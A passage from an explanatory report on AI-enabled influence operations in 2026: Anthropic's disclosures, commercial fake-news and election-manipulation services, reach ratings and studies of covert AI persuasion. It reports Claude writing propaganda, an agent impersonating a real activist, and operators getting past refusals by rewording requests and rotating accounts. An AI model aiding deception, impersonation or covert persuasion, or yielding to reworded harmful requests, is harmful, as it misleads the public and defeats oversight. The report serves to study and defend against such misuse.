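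Without such details, a company could not search its computers for the novice's malware, and an outside researcher could not find the personas and check Anthropic's account of them. Linvill and Warren's study of the earlier pro-Trump network was easier to check because they worked from public posts.

Roccia tried to fill the gap by guessing the prompts, with help from AI models. One guessed prompt was a question about whether a bot account should like, comment on or ignore a post to support a political goal. He acknowledged that the prompts were mainly assumptions. He then wrote rules to detect such prompts with NOVA, a free tool he had built that searches prompts for keywords, similar meanings and other signs of abuse. The rules could flag innocent people, since another guessed prompt was a request for a job posting in professional, native English. The rules are useful mainly to organizations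 that run AI systems and can see what users type, so they would not help Facebook find a fake account.

Anthropic did not explain the omissions in its report, but there are plausible reasons for them. Publishing exact prompts would show other people what works and help the operator reword requests to avoid the classifiers. Publishing a list of accounts could expose an innocent person if Anthropic had made a mistake, or warn the operator while X and Facebook were still investigating. A company can reduce these risks by passing the details to the platforms privately, although outsiders then have to take its findings on trust. These reasons are weaker for some items on Roccia's list. Criminals would learn nothing from the fingerprint of a malware file, and security companies could use it to block the file.

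Anthropic published much more in September 2026, when it named the companies it believed were behind two commercial influence operations. For one, it listed web domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. For the other, it published a sample of the fake news sites and their matching X accounts, and offered the full list separately. Other investigators can look up these sites and test the connections themselves.

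Anthropic still described most prompts instead of reproducing them, so it only partly met Roccia's main request. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), it also withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents in its cases about biological research, where it did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

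### Influence for hire in 2026

In April 2025, Anthropic expected more people to use AI models to run networks of social media bots semi-autonomously as the models improved. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, similarly lists more actors, more outsourcing and larger campaigns among the changes that AI was likely to bring.

Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a partial test of these expectations. It covers nine influence operations, some larger and more sophisticated than the 2025 network. Anthropic does not link any of them to that network, although Kenya and the United Arab Emirates appear in both reports. Two of the nine were commercial services.

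#### The French advertising agency

Anthropic traced one service to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operator had Claude write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, each paired with an account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts on X commented on the articles and spread them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists.

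Claude often started from a real journalist's story and slanted it for a particular country and political audience. Sometimes it rewrote the same story in opposite ideological directions for different sites. The prompts specified a fixed format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so software could publish the results automatically. The articles were also meant to raise the sites' rankings in search engines.

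Coordination mistakes exposed the network. The operator registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all on shared infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic thought one or more clients might have an interest in that conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was in charge. It described a "heavy focus" on Congo, based on 318 articles. Those articles were under 4% of the total, although the Congo page was also the network's most popular early on.

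#### The Istanbul technology company

Anthropic linked the other service to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. It made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their IP addresses to avoid detection.

The operator loaded census data and millions of voter records into the platform to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. The operator also ran a fake news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, and made up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some of these requests, in one case after recognizing a document as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and continued building the platform.

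#### How the forecast held up

The two services support the forecast about scale. The Malaysian platform had about ten times as many accounts as the 2025 network, and the French one added fake news sites. They also show that the market for paid influence still existed. *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that probably belonged to staff of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The users posed as Americans to criticize data centers, and they planned to use trustworthy Facebook personas with believable daily lives.

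The evidence on autonomy is weaker. In 2025, Claude decided how each persona should react to each post. Anthropic does not describe Claude making such decisions for either commercial service in 2026. For the French network, Claude wrote articles that followed a template. For the Malaysian platform, it helped to "engineer and run" the fake accounts, but Anthropic does not say which decisions it made for them.

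Two of the noncommercial operations were more autonomous in some respects. In one, run by a person in Bangladesh, a program requested batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude, and another program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. Anthropic called this semi-autonomous, but ordinary scheduling software seems to have provided most of the autonomy.

In the other operation, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used a Claude-based agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent copied his style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and held live political conversations with his contacts. It stored instructions in long-term memory and could keep producing content without a person directing each session, though the group had managers and a committee that approved material.

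Since Anthropic chose the nine cases for being notable, they can't show how common such operations have become.

### How far the operations spread

Anthropic assessed reach with the six-category scale that Ben Nimmo, then at the research company Graphika, set out in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform, and a Category Three operation reaches several of both. In Category Four, mainstream media pick up the content. In Category Five, celebrities, politicians or other prominent people spread it. Category Six operations lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence.

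| Operation in the September 2026 report | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | An unidentified local operator | One |
| Fake news sites on six continents | LKM Company, France | Two |
| Election platform for Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Istanbul | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Two |
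| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | People working for three state institutions | Three |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | One person in Bangladesh | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An actor linked to Emirati officials | Three |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking actor linked to a state influence network | Four |
| Articles for Russian state media | Individuals working with the outlets | No rating given |

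Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no engagement from real people. The widest genuine reach came through state media, which already had radio and television audiences. This suggests that these operators found it harder to get people's attention than to produce content.

Another explanation Anthropic offers is that it stopped several operations, including the French network, before they could build an audience. This is only partly convincing for the French network, which had been publishing since at least September 2025, while Anthropic's report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards. By the time it was stopped, the network had published almost 9,000 articles with little visible response.

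The ratings are rough. The Bangladeshi operation ranked in a higher category than the Malaysian one because matching videos appeared on several platforms, yet Anthropic found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience. Brookings, which published the scale, explains that analysts can use it without measuring whether anyone's behavior changed.

This is a particular problem for the slow, relationship-building approach that Lebedev, Moix and Klein described in 2025, when they called for new ways to evaluate such operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. A persona that spends a year gaining the trust of 50 people in a local business group could matter to a client yet remain in Category One.

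View counts would not reliably show whether an operation influenced people, because views can be faked. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views to send to a target, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Better evidence would include how often the same real people return to talk to a persona, and whether they repeat its arguments elsewhere. Anthropic can't easily collect this from conversations with Claude.

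### Whether covert persuasion works

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can covertly change people's minds. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

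Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments in which people are required to have a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to have one.

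Large effects can also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points. In a follow-up with the same participants in September 2026, 1.9 points of that shift remained.

The study by Velez and colleagues did not directly test fake accounts. People choose to use a chatbot and know it is a machine, while a persona claims to be a fellow citizen. A chatbot also talks to one person at a time, whereas twenty personas in a public discussion can make an unpopular opinion look widely shared, including to people who only read the comments. These differences could make fake accounts more persuasive than the covert chatbot was.

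Other differences work against fake accounts. A chatbot already has its user's attention, whereas a persona has to compete with everything else on the screen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers attention the harder problem. He describes a British study of more than 42,000 participants in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model. Most people who see a persona's comment just read it, so it is closer to a single written message than to a conversation.

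A closer test would show AI-written comments to people who do not know their source. This deception makes the test realistic but hard to justify. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran such an experiment on Reddit without authorization, then discontinued it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the AI agents' persuasive tactics.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that although AI persuasion has succeeded in experiments, there is still no evidence of it working outside them. This fits Anthropic's finding of low engagement, though a covert operation that worked well would be hard to notice.

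### Refusals, bans and their limits

Anthropic tries to stop influence operations partly by training Claude to refuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests on two Claude models available that April, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. On 600 election-related prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step methods of influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%, respectively.

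The longer conversations are the more relevant test because the Malaysian operator also worked step by step and reworded requests that Claude had refused. An operator who can keep trying could still benefit from a failure rate of 6% to 10%. If the simulated requests look more suspicious than a request for a friendly reply about taxes, the tests are also easier than a case like the 2025 network.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, lists managing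 personas and networks among the model's weaknesses. An operator may therefore still need to supply a framework like the one in the 2025 case.

When refusals fail, Anthropic can ban the operator, but only X and Facebook can remove the personas from their platforms, which is one reason to share account names with them. Operators can also return. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected further attempts, so it based its detection on the person's behavior. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service.

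Some operators switch from Claude to models that no company can shut off. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused too much trouble. The pro-Trump network had made a similar move in 2024. Klein's colleagues found a clear example in Mali, where a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on other models on local computers, so banning the consultant's account had no effect on it.
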